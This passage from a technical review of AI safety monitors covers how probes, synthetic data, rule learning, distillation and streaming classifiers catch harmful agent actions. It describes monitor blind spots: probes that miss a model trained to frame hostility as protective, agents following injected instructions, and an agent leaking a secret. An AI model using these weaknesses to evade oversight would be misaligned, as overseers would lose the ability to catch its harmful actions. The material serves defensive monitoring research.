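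Classifying text by whether the model favours "yes" or "no" as its answer needs no labels, and Tillman and Mossing found it a strong alternative to probes. Probes did better only with enough training data. Combining the model's answer with the probe's score added little over using the better of the two alone. Adding up to 32 labelled examples to the prompt didn't improve the model's answers and tended to make them worse on harassment and violence, perhaps because the passages were long. A developer with 20 labelled cases may therefore do better to train a probe on them than to put them in a monitor's prompt.

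The question adds computation, and how much depends on where it is placed. Suppose a session has 4,000 tokens, each question has 40, and the developer wants to check ten categories. If part of the question comes before the session, the model has to reprocess the session for each category, about 40,400 tokens in total. If the whole question comes after the session, the model can process the session once and then each question, about 4,400 tokens in total. Tillman and Mossing found that questions placed only at the end worked almost as well. An ordinary probe would process no extra tokens, so under a tight time limit, even a probe with the question at the end may be better suited to a second check than to a check on every action.

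The comparison leaves out a text model fine-tuned for the task. The paper notes informally that a much smaller moderation model trained on more data matched or slightly beat the best methods in the comparison on harassment and violence. The question's advantage is therefore clearest when a developer has too few labels to train a dedicated model.

### A synthetic start and a few real samples

A developer with almost no real examples can train a probe on synthetic ones and correct it later. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) did this for conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training samples in matched pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with varied tones, lengths and languages. McKenzie and colleagues discarded samples with ambiguous labels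 and those whose labels could be guessed from single words.

The preferred design was an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B. It learns one vector to weight each token and another to score it, then takes the weighted average of the scores. On six outside datasets, including doctors' notes and conversations involving tools, its mean AUC was above 0.91, comparable to that of language models with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters that read the text. If the activations are already available, the probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion, a million times as many.

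The probe looked much weaker at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model in the comparison caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is suitable as a standalone monitor where false alarms affect users directly, and they recommend using the probe as a first filter.

They then trained the probe further on a few samples from the datasets it would be used on, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 samples improved it noticeably, and with more samples it outperformed the best prompted language model. Even with 256 real samples, a probe trained on both synthetic and real data did better than one trained only on real data. Training on synthetic data first and real data afterwards worked slightly better than mixing them. With few labels, a simple probe that averages over all tokens did better than the attention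 probe, which has twice as many weights to fit.

This is encouraging for a team that can label a few dozen of its own sessions, but the extra samples came from the same datasets as the test cases. The gain therefore shows how quickly a probe adapts to a known setting, and is little evidence of how it would perform in a new one. GPT-4o also labeled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's judgments of what is high-stakes, although human labels on a subset mostly agreed with them. Some errors were crude, such as when a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit was classified as high-stakes until McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency".

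### Turning user reports into rules

All the methods so far change a probe's weights. LiSA, the system that Kim and colleagues built for correcting a classifier after deployment, leaves the weights alone and changes what the classifier reads. The classifier is a prompted language model that allows or refuses each case. Users occasionally report a mistake, and LiSA uses the reports as follows:

1. At the end of each day, a stronger language model turns the new reports into at most three general rules, each recommending that the classifier allow or refuse a kind of case.
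2. LiSA merges rules with similar meanings and counts how often each has agreed with the corrected label (*s*) and how often it has conflicted with it (*c*).
3. It looks for groups of similar cases with conflicting labels, and writes narrower rules that list what distinguishes the allowed cases from the refused ones.
4. When a new case arrives, it retrieves up to two rules of each type and adds them to the prompt. It withholds any general rule that has too little evidence behind it. If no rule is left, the classifier decides as it did before.

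The evidence test starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for a rule's accuracy. After *s* agreements and *c* conflicts, the accuracy follows a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution. LiSA uses the rule only if the 5th percentile of this distribution is at least 0.55. With no conflicts, that percentile is 0.05^(1/(1 + *s*)), which is 0.549 after four agreements and 0.607 after five. A rule with no conflicts therefore needs five agreements, while one with a single conflict needs about seven. If the test used only the share of agreements, a rule with one agreement and no conflicts would score the same as a rule with fifty agreements and no conflicts.

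Kim and colleagues simulated deployment on two privacy benchmarks and on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. The privacy tests ran for ten days with 50 cases a day, and AgentHarm ran for five days with 60 cases a day. After each day, the system learned the correct labels of the cases it had got wrong. The table gives the final macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each of the two verdicts and averages the two scores. A perfect classifier scores 1. The columns show how the score changed when some of the reported labels were wrong.

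| Method | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged classifier | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Checklist built from past failures | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Retrieval of similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules without an evidence test | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General rules apply each report to many later cases, which increases both the benefit of correct reports and the damage from wrong ones. That is why they beat retrieval of past cases when all reports were correct but fell slightly behind when 20% were wrong. The narrower rules accounted for most of LiSA's advantage when reports were correct, but the evidence test mattered more when 20% were wrong. In that setting, removing the test lowered LiSA's score from 0.917 to 0.854, and replacing it with one based on the plain share of agreements lowered the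 score to 0.883.

However, the evidence test is weaker than it looks, because a new rule starts with credit for every report from that day whose corrected label matches its recommendation, even if the report concerned a different subject. If the classifier wrongly refused five cases in a day and made no other mistakes, any new rule that recommends allowing something would pass the test before it had guided any decisions.

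Real reports would also be less helpful than simulated ones. The simulation reported every mistake, while a real user is more likely to notice a blocked action than a harmful one that went through, so real reports could make the rules more permissive. Kim and colleagues flipped each label independently, but a team that misunderstands a policy will repeat the same wrong report, and the evidence test would count each repetition as support.

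LiSA learns offline, using an average of about 2,700 tokens per reported mistake. But during use, its prompt requires the classifier to reason in writing about whether each retrieved rule applies, which delays every verdict.

### From text to agent actions

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested a small training set on leaking a secret, which is closer to a harmful agent action. An agent holds a secret, such as a password for deploying software, and is told never to share it. A second agent asks for it over up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's replies or tool calls, a logistic probe on its activations predicts whether it is about to reveal the secret.

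The training data for the agent based on Qwen3-32B had 66 leaks and 2,910 other calls. The probe's threshold was set to flag 5% of calls in harmless training episodes. On new episodes, it caught 31 of 38 leaks (82%, Wilson interval 67% to 91%). A commercial text monitor with no training on the task caught 10 at a similar rate of false alarms. The experiment shows that a few dozen positive examples can be enough for one narrow kind of action. Raghav did not try balanced training, so it is unclear how much the 2,910 other calls contributed.

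Using the model's activations added little. A simple classifier based on word counts in the latest message, trained on the same calls, had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the probe, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the probe's advantage over the untrained monitor therefore came from having labels. This is good news for developers without access to a model's internals, but word counts may work this well only because all six scenarios follow one template.

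The probe also failed to distinguish forbidden disclosures from permitted ones. Immediately after the agent had read the secret, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures of either kind. Its training data contained no permitted disclosures, so it had learned to recognise that any disclosure was coming. Permitted disclosures would have been much more useful negative examples than another thousand uneventful calls.

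*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) shows the same problem with prompt injection. In one set of 280 agent tasks, the agent followed hidden instructions in 141, ignored them in 99, and encountered none in 40. A probe trained to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the rest mostly detected whether hidden instructions were present. It perfectly separated cases with hidden instructions from those without, but predicted which of the cases with them would turn unsafe with an AUC of only 0.67. When Sinha dropped the 40 cases without hidden instructions and trained a logistic probe on the other 240, the AUC rose to 0.85. Choosing better negative examples helped more here than adding more of them would have, although with two other language models, training worked better with the cases without hidden instructions included.

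That logistic probe generalized poorly. Its AUC fell to 0.57 on other styles of injected instruction, where a class-average probe scored 0.76. On travel booking, a different field of work, the logistic probe scored 0.68 and the class-average probe 0.84. The ranking is tentative because these tests had only 33 and 15 unsafe cases, but it agrees with McKenzie and colleagues' finding that simpler probes work better with little data.

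Adding harmless examples cannot make up for a missing type of harmful example. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) trained two models to behave with nearly the same hostility, but trained one of them on reasoning that presented the hostility as protective. Probes almost never detected that model, though they detected the other more than 95% of the time. A probe trained only on an agent's honest mistakes may likewise miss deliberate misuse.

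The training methods therefore apply to agents better than the sample sizes do. Weighting the classes, keeping the probe simple and using plentiful harmless examples make sense for a single, well-defined action. But Claude Code ships with more than twenty blocking rules, and if each needed as many examples as Raghav's leaks did, a developer would need over 1,300. Alfano and colleagues cover a broad range of computer misuse, and their learning curve extends to a million labelled chunks.

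With fewer labels than that, a developer would probably gain most from adding harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. For the agent that was about to delete branches on a shared server, those are sessions in which the user had asked it to delete them.

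## Experiments with generated examples and machine labels

Harmless sessions that closely resemble harmful ones are hard to find in logs, but a language model can write both kinds. It can also label recorded sessions that nobody has time to read. This makes training sets of a thousand to a million examples practical. However, every pipeline described here also used real examples, and adding generated data could raise scores on generated test cases while lowering them on recorded ones. These results don't support some developers' conclusion that generated data can replace real data.

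### From a written policy to a trained classifier

Most pipelines follow roughly the same steps, shown here for a rule against deleting shared work without permission:

1. The developer writes a policy. O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, describe the format that the company DynamoAI uses: a name, a description, lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, and sometimes examples. Here the allowed list would include deleting branches that the user has named.
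2. A language model writes harmful and harmless cases that fit the policy. DynamoAI's generator also writes a reason for each label.
3. The generator varies the cases. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, start from examples written by experts, expand each concept into related ones, build these into realistic requests and then change the style. "Clean up old branches" might become "tidy the repo before Friday".
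4. A filter removes cases with doubtful labels. Ilin and colleagues, who work at Apple, have several language models vote on each label. DynamoAI has the generator check its own.
5. A small classifier trains on the remaining cases.
6. The developer looks for cases that the classifier gets wrong, generates more like them and trains it again.

Agents make the second step harder. A generated session has to stay consistent, so a branch the agent deletes can't reappear in a later listing, and the tool results have to look like real output. Projects such as *AgentDoG* generate whole trajectories, but the comparisons below use single messages or images, which are easier to generate and check.

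### Generated and real training data compared

O'Neill and colleagues trained the same classifiers on generated data and on real data, then tested both versions on public collections of toxic, unsafe or manipulative prompts. They started from two small language models, E5 and RoBERTa. The table gives average F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Classifier | Test sets | Generated data | Real data |
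|---|---|---|---|
| E5, one policy | 7 | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| E5, many policies | 7 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| RoBERTa, one policy | 6 | 0.579 | 0.565 |
| RoBERTa, many policies | 6 | 0.680 | 0.631 |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that generated data outperforms real data. Three of the four rows support this. The exception is the one-policy E5 classifier, and it is due to a single test set, OpenAI's moderation data, on which the classifier scored 0.702 when trained on generated data and 0.867 when trained on real data. On the other six test sets, its averages were nearly equal, at 0.840 with generated data and 0.838 with real data.

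The rows for many policies are a weaker test than they appear, because both versions of those classifiers had first trained on a million generated samples covering 251,000 policies. Only the final round of training differed, and the best of them used fewer than 1,000 samples in that round. Where a public collection had its own training set, the generator also received real unsafe examples from it to imitate. Where a collection had none, the "real" version trained on other data from the same domain, which put it at a disadvantage. The results suggest that generated data can match real data when real examples guide the generator.

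Training on many policies made a larger difference than the source of the data. With generated data, it raised the E5 classifier's average from 0.820 to 0.905. A classifier trained on many policies needed one pass through the examples for a new policy, compared with eight for a classifier without that training. It did nearly as well with no examples for the new policy. This could help a developer who has twenty blocking rules and a handful of cases for each.

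Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained language models on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt. The models improved on unseen tasks in neighbouring domains but sometimes failed to follow a prompt that had changed completely. A developer who rewrites a rule therefore has to test whether the classifier applies the new version.

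O'Neill and colleagues also tested on four datasets that a compliance officer and other annotators had labelled by hand. The one-policy classifier beat a prompted GPT-4o by six F1 points on forbidden financial advice and three on prompt injection. The two were within about a point of each other on unsafe discussions and tax advice.

### Imitating real users

A classifier trained on generated examples can learn the generator's style instead of the harm, as Tyagi and Heimersheim suspected of their spam probes. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), from the bank JPMorgan Chase, tries to make generated queries more like real ones by using two language models. The generator reads some real harmless queries and a description of what to forbid, then writes harmful queries. The discriminator then gets a real query and a generated one, picks the generated one and explains its choice. A third component,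 the optimiser, uses these explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt, and the cycle repeats until the changes stop helping.

The experiments tested the method on two of the bank's applications. For prompt injection, the training set had 500 real harmless queries and 500 generated harmful ones. For off-topic questions, it had 250 of each. All the test queries were real and labelled by people. The table gives macro-F1, with accuracy in brackets.

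| Classifier | Prompt injection | Off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, trained with the full method | 0.92 (95%) | 0.66 (76%) |
| Gemma-3-1B, trained on one pass of generation | 0.86 (92%) | 0.45 (73%) |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.73 (78%) | 0.45 (72%) |
| Gemma-3-1B, untrained | 0.45 (80%) | 0.44 (77%) |

This is good evidence that a model with a billion parameters can learn a narrow rule without any real harmful examples in its training set. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is less informative because another language model wrote its prompt, and a person might have written a better one.

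The off-topic result is much weaker than the ranking suggests. Of the 200 test queries, 154 were on topic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be 77% accurate. The untrained model was also 77% accurate, and the trained model was 76% accurate. Judging by its two scores, the trained model caught roughly half of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 on-topic ones, a false-positive rate near 15%.

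The training sets are also flawed because every harmless query was real and every harmful one was generated. A classifier could separate them perfectly by recognising the generator's style. Lakara and colleagues had this problem with the discriminator. When they let its prompt evolve too, the discriminator drifted from spotting generated text to spotting harmful text, so they kept its prompt fixed. The classifiers' scores are still meaningful because the test contained no generated text. A classifier that relied on style would have failed that test, though it would have scored nearly perfectly on a test set built like the training set.

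### How much to generate, and how hard to make it

Ilin and colleagues generated up to a million queries, half of them safe, and trained a classifier with 300 million parameters. Of their test sets, WildGuard comes from a project that generated adversarial prompts, ToxicChat contains real conversations with a chatbot, and OpenAI's moderation set draws on real interactions. The table gives F1 scores.

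| Training data | WildGuard | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.829 | 0.492 | 0.632 |
| 100,000 augmented samples | 0.776 | 0.589 | 0.627 |
| 200,000 | 0.813 | 0.581 | 0.650 |
| 500,000 | 0.796 | 0.560 | 0.661 |
| 1 million | 0.855 | 0.554 | 0.647 |

On ToxicChat, the first 100,000 samples helped most, and the score fell with each further addition. On WildGuard, the largest set, with a million samples, gave the best result. A developer who tested only on WildGuard would have chosen that set, which had the lowest ToxicChat score of the four augmented sets.

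Removing generated samples worked better than adding them. Ilin and colleagues turned each generated query into an embedding, a vector that summarises a text, and kept only those close to real ToxicChat examples of the same class (a cosine similarity of at least 0.60). Training on the smaller set raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77. The filter used a small set of ToxicChat validation examples, so part of the gain comes from adapting to that dataset. For an agent developer, a few dozen labelled sessions may be more useful for filtering generated data this way than as extra training data, though none of the studies covered here tested this on agents.

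A second filter uses the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the labelled answer a low probability. Ilin and colleagues added a term to the training objective that spreads the losses into separate groups, then removed the group with the highest average loss, treating its examples as probable labelling errors. F1 rose on all four of their test sets, for example from 0.492 to 0.589 on ToxicChat. The most striking result, a rise from 0.846 to 0.988 on HarmBench, deserves caution because HarmBench has only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 1. Precision there is always 1, and the two scores correspond to recall of 73% and 98%.

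The last step of the pipeline, generating more examples like those the classifier gets wrong, was the riskiest. Ilin and colleagues ranked the training examples by loss, discarded the top 20% as likely errors and selected the remaining ones with above-average loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on these, used it to write 10,000 new examples and retrained the classifier. They then trained the generator with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs with a higher reward. The reward was the classifier's loss, so harder examples scored higher.

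| Classifier, tested on ToxicChat | F1 | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new examples | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| After training on 10,000 hard examples | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| After one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, rose after the first 10,000 examples while F1 fell, so the classifier ranked cases better but its threshold no longer suited them. Recalibrating might have recovered some of the lost F1. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, both measures were below their starting values.

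When Ilin and colleagues read the new examples, they found that the generator was producing safe text labelled "unsafe" and unsafe text labelled "safe". The reward makes this almost inevitable, because it is the classifier's loss on each example, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the example's label. An ambiguous case has *p* = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, while a plainly harmless case labelled "unsafe" might have *p* = 0.01 and a loss of 4.6. Mislabelling an easy case therefore earned almost seven times the reward of writing a difficult one. A reward for difficulty needs an independent check on the label, and that check has to work on the cases where the classifier is uncertain.

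### Pairs that differ in one feature

Another way to produce difficult examples is to edit a real one just enough to change its label. *SAFETYPAIRS* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) does this with images. A language model reads a written reason why an image is unsafe and writes an instruction for a small edit, such as removing a weapon. An image editor makes the edit, and a vision-language model checks the result by answering about five yes-or-no questions on what should have changed and what should have stayed the same.

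The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and people rejected 23% of the rest, leaving 1,510 pairs, or about one edit in five. Prompted vision-language models did worse on these pairs than on ordinary images. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 68% to 63%, and its recall from 46% to 39%. The most common error was to call both images in a pair safe.

Helbling and colleagues then trained linear probes on 2 to 32 images per class, with and without the edited safe versions of the unsafe images. Adding the edited images raised F1 and AUC on ordinary images that the probes had not trained on. Some of the gain may come simply from having more safe images, since the edited ones were added to the training set.

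Pairs should give a more precise estimate of the difference between the class averages, because whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out. With *N* unrelated examples in each class, that difference has variance 2σ²/*N* along a given direction. With *N* pairs whose members have correlation *ρ* along that direction, the variance is 2σ²(1 − *ρ*)/*N*. If *ρ* = 0.9, five pairs give as precise an estimate as 50 unrelated examples of each class. This benefit applies to features that have nothing to do with harm, such as the background of an image or the programming language in a coding session.

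The recorded session of the agent that was about to delete shared branches could be paired with a copy in which the user also writes "delete the merged branches on the server too". As in SafetyPairs, this edit turns a harmful case into a harmless one, and the scarce harmful example stays unchanged. Everything after the edit would need checking, because an agent with permission might have written something different before the command. The edited copies would also all contain a sentence written by a model, which a classifier could learn to associate with harmless sessions, so some harmful sessions should have an irrelevant model-written sentence inserted too.

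### Paying for reasoning once

A large model that reasons in writing before each verdict can be accurate but slow. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce what a teacher model produces, so that the developer pays for the teacher's reasoning during training and not at every check. In the simplest version the student learns the teacher's probabilities. It minimises:

loss = Σ *p*_T(*y*) × log(*p*_T(*y*)/*p*_S(*y*))

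The sum runs over the possible labels *y*, and *p*_T and *p*_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for each label. If the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.7, the student learns to match that probability, which carries more information than the label alone.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, also distil the teacher's reasoning. The teacher, ARBITER, writes the best argument that a prompt is safe, then the best argument that it is unsafe, then a comparison of the two. The student, LR-Guard, appends 32 special tokens to the prompt, eight for each argument and sixteen for the comparison, and processes them all at once without writing out any reasoning. Training pushes the student's activations at each stage's tokens towards a summary of the teacher's activations at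 that stage.

Islam and colleagues trained three versions, each on a different collection of prompts. The table shows each version's F1 on the collection it was trained on and its average F1 on the other two.

| Training collection | Teacher, same collection | LR-Guard, same collection | Teacher, other two | LR-Guard, other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.780 | 0.766 |
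| WildGuardMix | 0.891 | 0.889 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| ToxicChat | 0.823 | 0.837 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

The teacher and student score within about 1.5 points of each other throughout. Both do much worse on unfamiliar collections, so a faster student still has most of the teacher's weakness there.

LR-Guard was about 19 times faster than the teacher, taking 0.51 seconds compared with 9.8 when processing one prompt at a time. LR-Guard spent most of that time writing a final answer that included the phrases that make the prompt unsafe. When it gave only its verdict, it took 0.07 seconds, compared with 9.4 for the teacher. That is fast enough to check a tool call before it runs, although these prompts are much shorter than an agent's session.

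With batches of 50 prompts, LR-Guard took 0.061 seconds per prompt and the teacher 0.66. These figures measure throughput. An agent waiting for one verdict would have to wait for the whole batch, which took LR-Guard about three seconds. The figures can still be used to estimate total computing time. Running the teacher on 100,000 training prompts at 0.66 seconds each would take about 18 hours on one processor. Using LR-Guard instead of the teacher saves about 0.6 seconds per check, so it would take about 110,000 checks to recover those 18 hours, not counting the time needed to train LR-Guard.

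A student can also learn the teacher's mistakes. Islam and colleagues limit this by comparing the teacher's verdict with the dataset's label. When the two conflict, LR-Guard doesn't use the teacher's verdict or comparison, and it gives the two opposing cases a quarter of their normal weight. This requires an independent label for every training example, so a team whose only labels come from the teacher can't use it.

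LR-Guard can write out reasoning after its verdict on request, which brings the total time to 2.8 seconds. A separate component learns to reproduce the teacher's text from the student's internal state, so the explanation is better evidence of what the teacher would have written than of why the student flagged the prompt. The internal state does influence the verdict, since confidence in the correct answer generally fell when Islam and colleagues swapped in activations from a prompt with the opposite label.

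### Choosing which real cases people label

If people can label only a few hundred recorded cases, choosing them at random wastes nearly all the labels on harmless actions. When one action in 10,000 is harmful, 1,000 random actions contain 0.1 harmful ones on average. At that base rate, 1,000 actions flagged by Anthropic's classifier would contain about 20 harmful ones, given the 2% precision estimated earlier.

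In active learning, a classifier selects which examples people label next. OpenAI uses a related idea in LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data for safety evaluations. Logistic classifiers on embeddings suit this job because they can start from few labels and retrain quickly. In the Bank of England working paper *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill tested such classifiers on 17 sentence-classification tasks and found that they performed strongly with only tens of labelled examples.

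A basic labelling loop starts with a few labelled cases and an embedding of every recorded case. The developer fits the classifier, scores all the unlabelled cases, sends a selection to a reasoning model or a person for labelling, adds the new labels and fits the classifier again. Selecting the highest-scoring cases finds more harm of a known kind. Selecting cases near the threshold shows where the boundary should be, because a label there can change the classification of many similar cases. Neither method is likely to find a kind of harm that the classifier scores near zero, so some of the selected cases should be unlike anything labelled so far.

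Loss can also help choose which examples to show an expert. Ilin and colleagues discarded the 20% of examples with the highest loss because they had no easy way to tell errors from unusual cases. A person can tell them apart, so in a small dataset those examples are probably the best ones for an expert to review. Some will have wrong labels, and others will be rare harms that the classifier hasn't learned yet.

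Actively selected cases make a poor test set on their own. Suppose a classifier flags 4,083 of a million actions, and people find 83 harmful ones among them. To estimate how many it missed, they also label 1,000 random actions from the 995,917 it didn't flag, and find none harmful. Wilson's upper limit for zero in 1,000 is 0.38%, so up to about 3,800 harmful actions could remain, and recall could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold narrows this range if most of the missed actions score there. The developer then has to weight each labelled case by one over its chance of selection, or the sampling will bias the estimate.

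Before using labels of any kind, a developer should also check how well they agree with an expert's. The plain percentage of matching labels is misleading when harm is rare. Suppose an expert and a judge model each flag 10 of 1,000 actions, but only five are the same. They agree on 99% of actions. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.99, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both flagged 1% of actions at random, 0.9802. Kappa is therefore about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This reflects much better than the 99% agreement that each flags only about half of what the other flags.

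### What a judge's mistakes do to the student and to the score

A student can tolerate random labelling errors. Suppose a judge labels a share *J* of harmful cases as harmful, and also a share *k* of harmless ones, regardless of what they contain. The probability that it labels a case *x* harmful is then:

*k* + (*J* − *k*) × P(*x* is harmful)

If *J* is greater than *k*, this rises with the true probability of harm, so a student with enough data will still rank cases correctly. But the errors increase the number of examples needed. If 10% of the labels in a balanced training set are flipped, the difference between the class averages shrinks by a fifth, and a difference-of-means probe needs about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many examples for the same precision.

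Systematic errors are worse. If a judge treats a loosely related remark as consent, as Anthropic's classifier often did, a student trained on its labels will learn to do the same, and more machine labels will only make it better at reproducing the mistake. Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes, but models trained on similar data may share this one.

Filters can cause the same problem by removing examples. The voting rule that Ilin and colleagues describe removes a case labelled "safe" only if the judges disagree with high confidence, but it removes a case labelled unsafe whenever the judges fail to identify it as unsafe. This removes many wrong labels, but also every harmful example that the judges can't recognise. A student model could have learned from those examples to detect harms that the judges miss.

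The effect on the score can be even larger. Suppose a judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate labels a million recorded actions, of which 100 are harmful. It correctly labels 90 actions as harmful and wrongly labels about 1,000 others as harmful. Against these labels, a perfect classifier would appear to have a recall of 8%, while a student model that copied the judge exactly would score 100%. In a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless cases, and a judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the perfect classifier would have a measured recall of 95% and precision of 90%, and the copy would again score 100% on both. The scores of McKenzie and colleagues' probe could be distorted in the same way, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data.

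Recorded cases labelled by people avoid this problem. The clearest positive result here with such cases is the Fence experiment on prompt injection, which covered one application at one bank. Its test used 114 real injection attempts, 467 real harmless queries and no generated text. The hand-labelled tests from O'Neill and colleagues support the same conclusion for a few more policies. For agent actions, developers also have to simulate harmful cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic as tests of its internal monitors. Reporting recall separately for recorded and simulated cases would show whether a classifier has learned to recognise the harm or only features of the simulation.

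## Experiments on text classifiers that judge unfinished output

A streaming classifier must judge a response while the model is still writing it, but a label for the finished response doesn't show where the harm began. To work around this, researchers have tried token labels, forecasts, signals inside existing classifiers and checks at the ends of sentences. All of these methods catch most harmful chat responses, and they catch many of them early. It is less clear how often they stop a response too early, because most timing tests reward premature stops. None of the experiments covered here tested tool calls, where a developer has less reason to stop early.

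### The task and the trouble with whole-response labels

After each token *t*, the classifier receives the user's request *x* and the prefix, which is the output so far (*y*₁ to *y*ₜ), and returns "continue" or "stop". The stopping time *τ* is the first *t* at which it returns "stop". A response gets through only if the classifier returns "continue" for every prefix, so there are 200 chances for a false alarm in a 200-token response.

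The simplest way to train a streaming classifier is to give every token the label of the whole response, but this can label the same opening harmless in one example and harmful in another. For example, two training responses might both begin "I'll start by listing the branches", after which one asks the user which branches to delete and the other explains how to destroy a colleague's work. If half of the training responses with this opening are harmful, the best score the classifier can learn for it is 0.5, even though nearly every real response that starts this way may be harmless. When there are few harmful examples, the classifier may also mistake an opening phrase they share by chance for a sign of harm.

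A developer could instead train on complete responses and then apply the classifier to prefixes. Li, Sheng and colleagues tested this with several language models in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025). A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless responses when given the complete text, but 21% when given successive prefixes. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the share rose from 7% to 37%. Models of both sizes trained on labelled tokens wrongly stopped only about 2% of harmless responses.

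### Measuring when a classifier stops

Let *g* be the position of the first harmful token, *τ* the position at which the classifier stops the response, and *T* the response's full length. Suppose the system shows each token immediately, and everything from *g* onwards is harmful. The stop then exposes *τ* − *g* + 1 harmful tokens, or none if it is premature (*τ* < *g*), and saves *T* − *τ* tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) counts a stop as on time if it comes no later than the end of the sentence in which the harm begins.

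In an invented 200-token response, the first harmful token is number 81 and its sentence ends at token 95:

| Classifier stops at | Harmful tokens exposed | Tokens saved | On time? | Premature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 40 | 0 | 160 | Yes | Yes |
| Token 85 | 5 | 115 | Yes | No |
| Token 120 | 40 | 80 | No | No |

The premature stop exposes the fewest harmful tokens, saves the most tokens overall and still counts as on time. A classifier that stopped every response at its second token would score even better on these measures, so they are useful only alongside the false-positive rate on harmless responses.

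*SentGuard* measures the share of harmful responses that a classifier catches within the first *K* sentences, counted from the start of the response rather than the start of the harm. It also reports the average sentence at which the classifier first flags a response. This average excludes the responses that the classifier misses, so a classifier that caught only a tenth of harmful responses, all in the first sentence, would have a perfect average of 1.

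### Labels for each token

Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 request-response pairs. Three existing moderation systems voted on whether each newly generated response was harmful, and a language model then labelled every sentence. In each harmful sentence, a simple rule marked nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and all other words as harmless. The researchers had also tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing how likely each word was under a safety-trained model and an uncensored one, but neither method gave reasonable labels.

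They used FineHarm to train the Streaming Content Monitor, which learns to score both the individual tokens and the whole response. An extra term in the loss encourages the two to agree:

loss = −log(1 − *h* + *h* × *m*)

Here *h* is the score for the whole response and *m* is the highest token score. If *h* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. If *m* rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. The term therefore trains the classifier to give a high score to at least one token in any response that it scores as harmful overall. Without this term, the recall of the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 97% to 92%.

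The monitor ends a response once it has judged *k* tokens harmful. Raising *k* increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. On the FineHarm test set, macro-F1 was between 0.956 and 0.979 depending on model size, and the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average.

These scores partly reflect how well the monitor learned FineHarm's labelling procedure. The 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.972 on harmful responses in FineHarm. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three public collections, where its F1 averaged 0.745. The labelling rule may also encourage the monitor to react to single words. In a harmful sentence about deleting a colleague's branches, for example, the rule labels even the word "branches" as harmful.

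The streaming version of Qwen3Guard uses a labelling method that takes more compute. For each prefix of a harmful response, several language models write continuations, and the full-response version of Qwen3Guard judges them. If it rates at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, a larger model judges whether the prefix is already unsafe on its own. This second check is necessary because a model answering a dangerous request may produce harm after almost any opening, even an innocent one. The first token that meets both conditions and every token after it get the label of the whole response.

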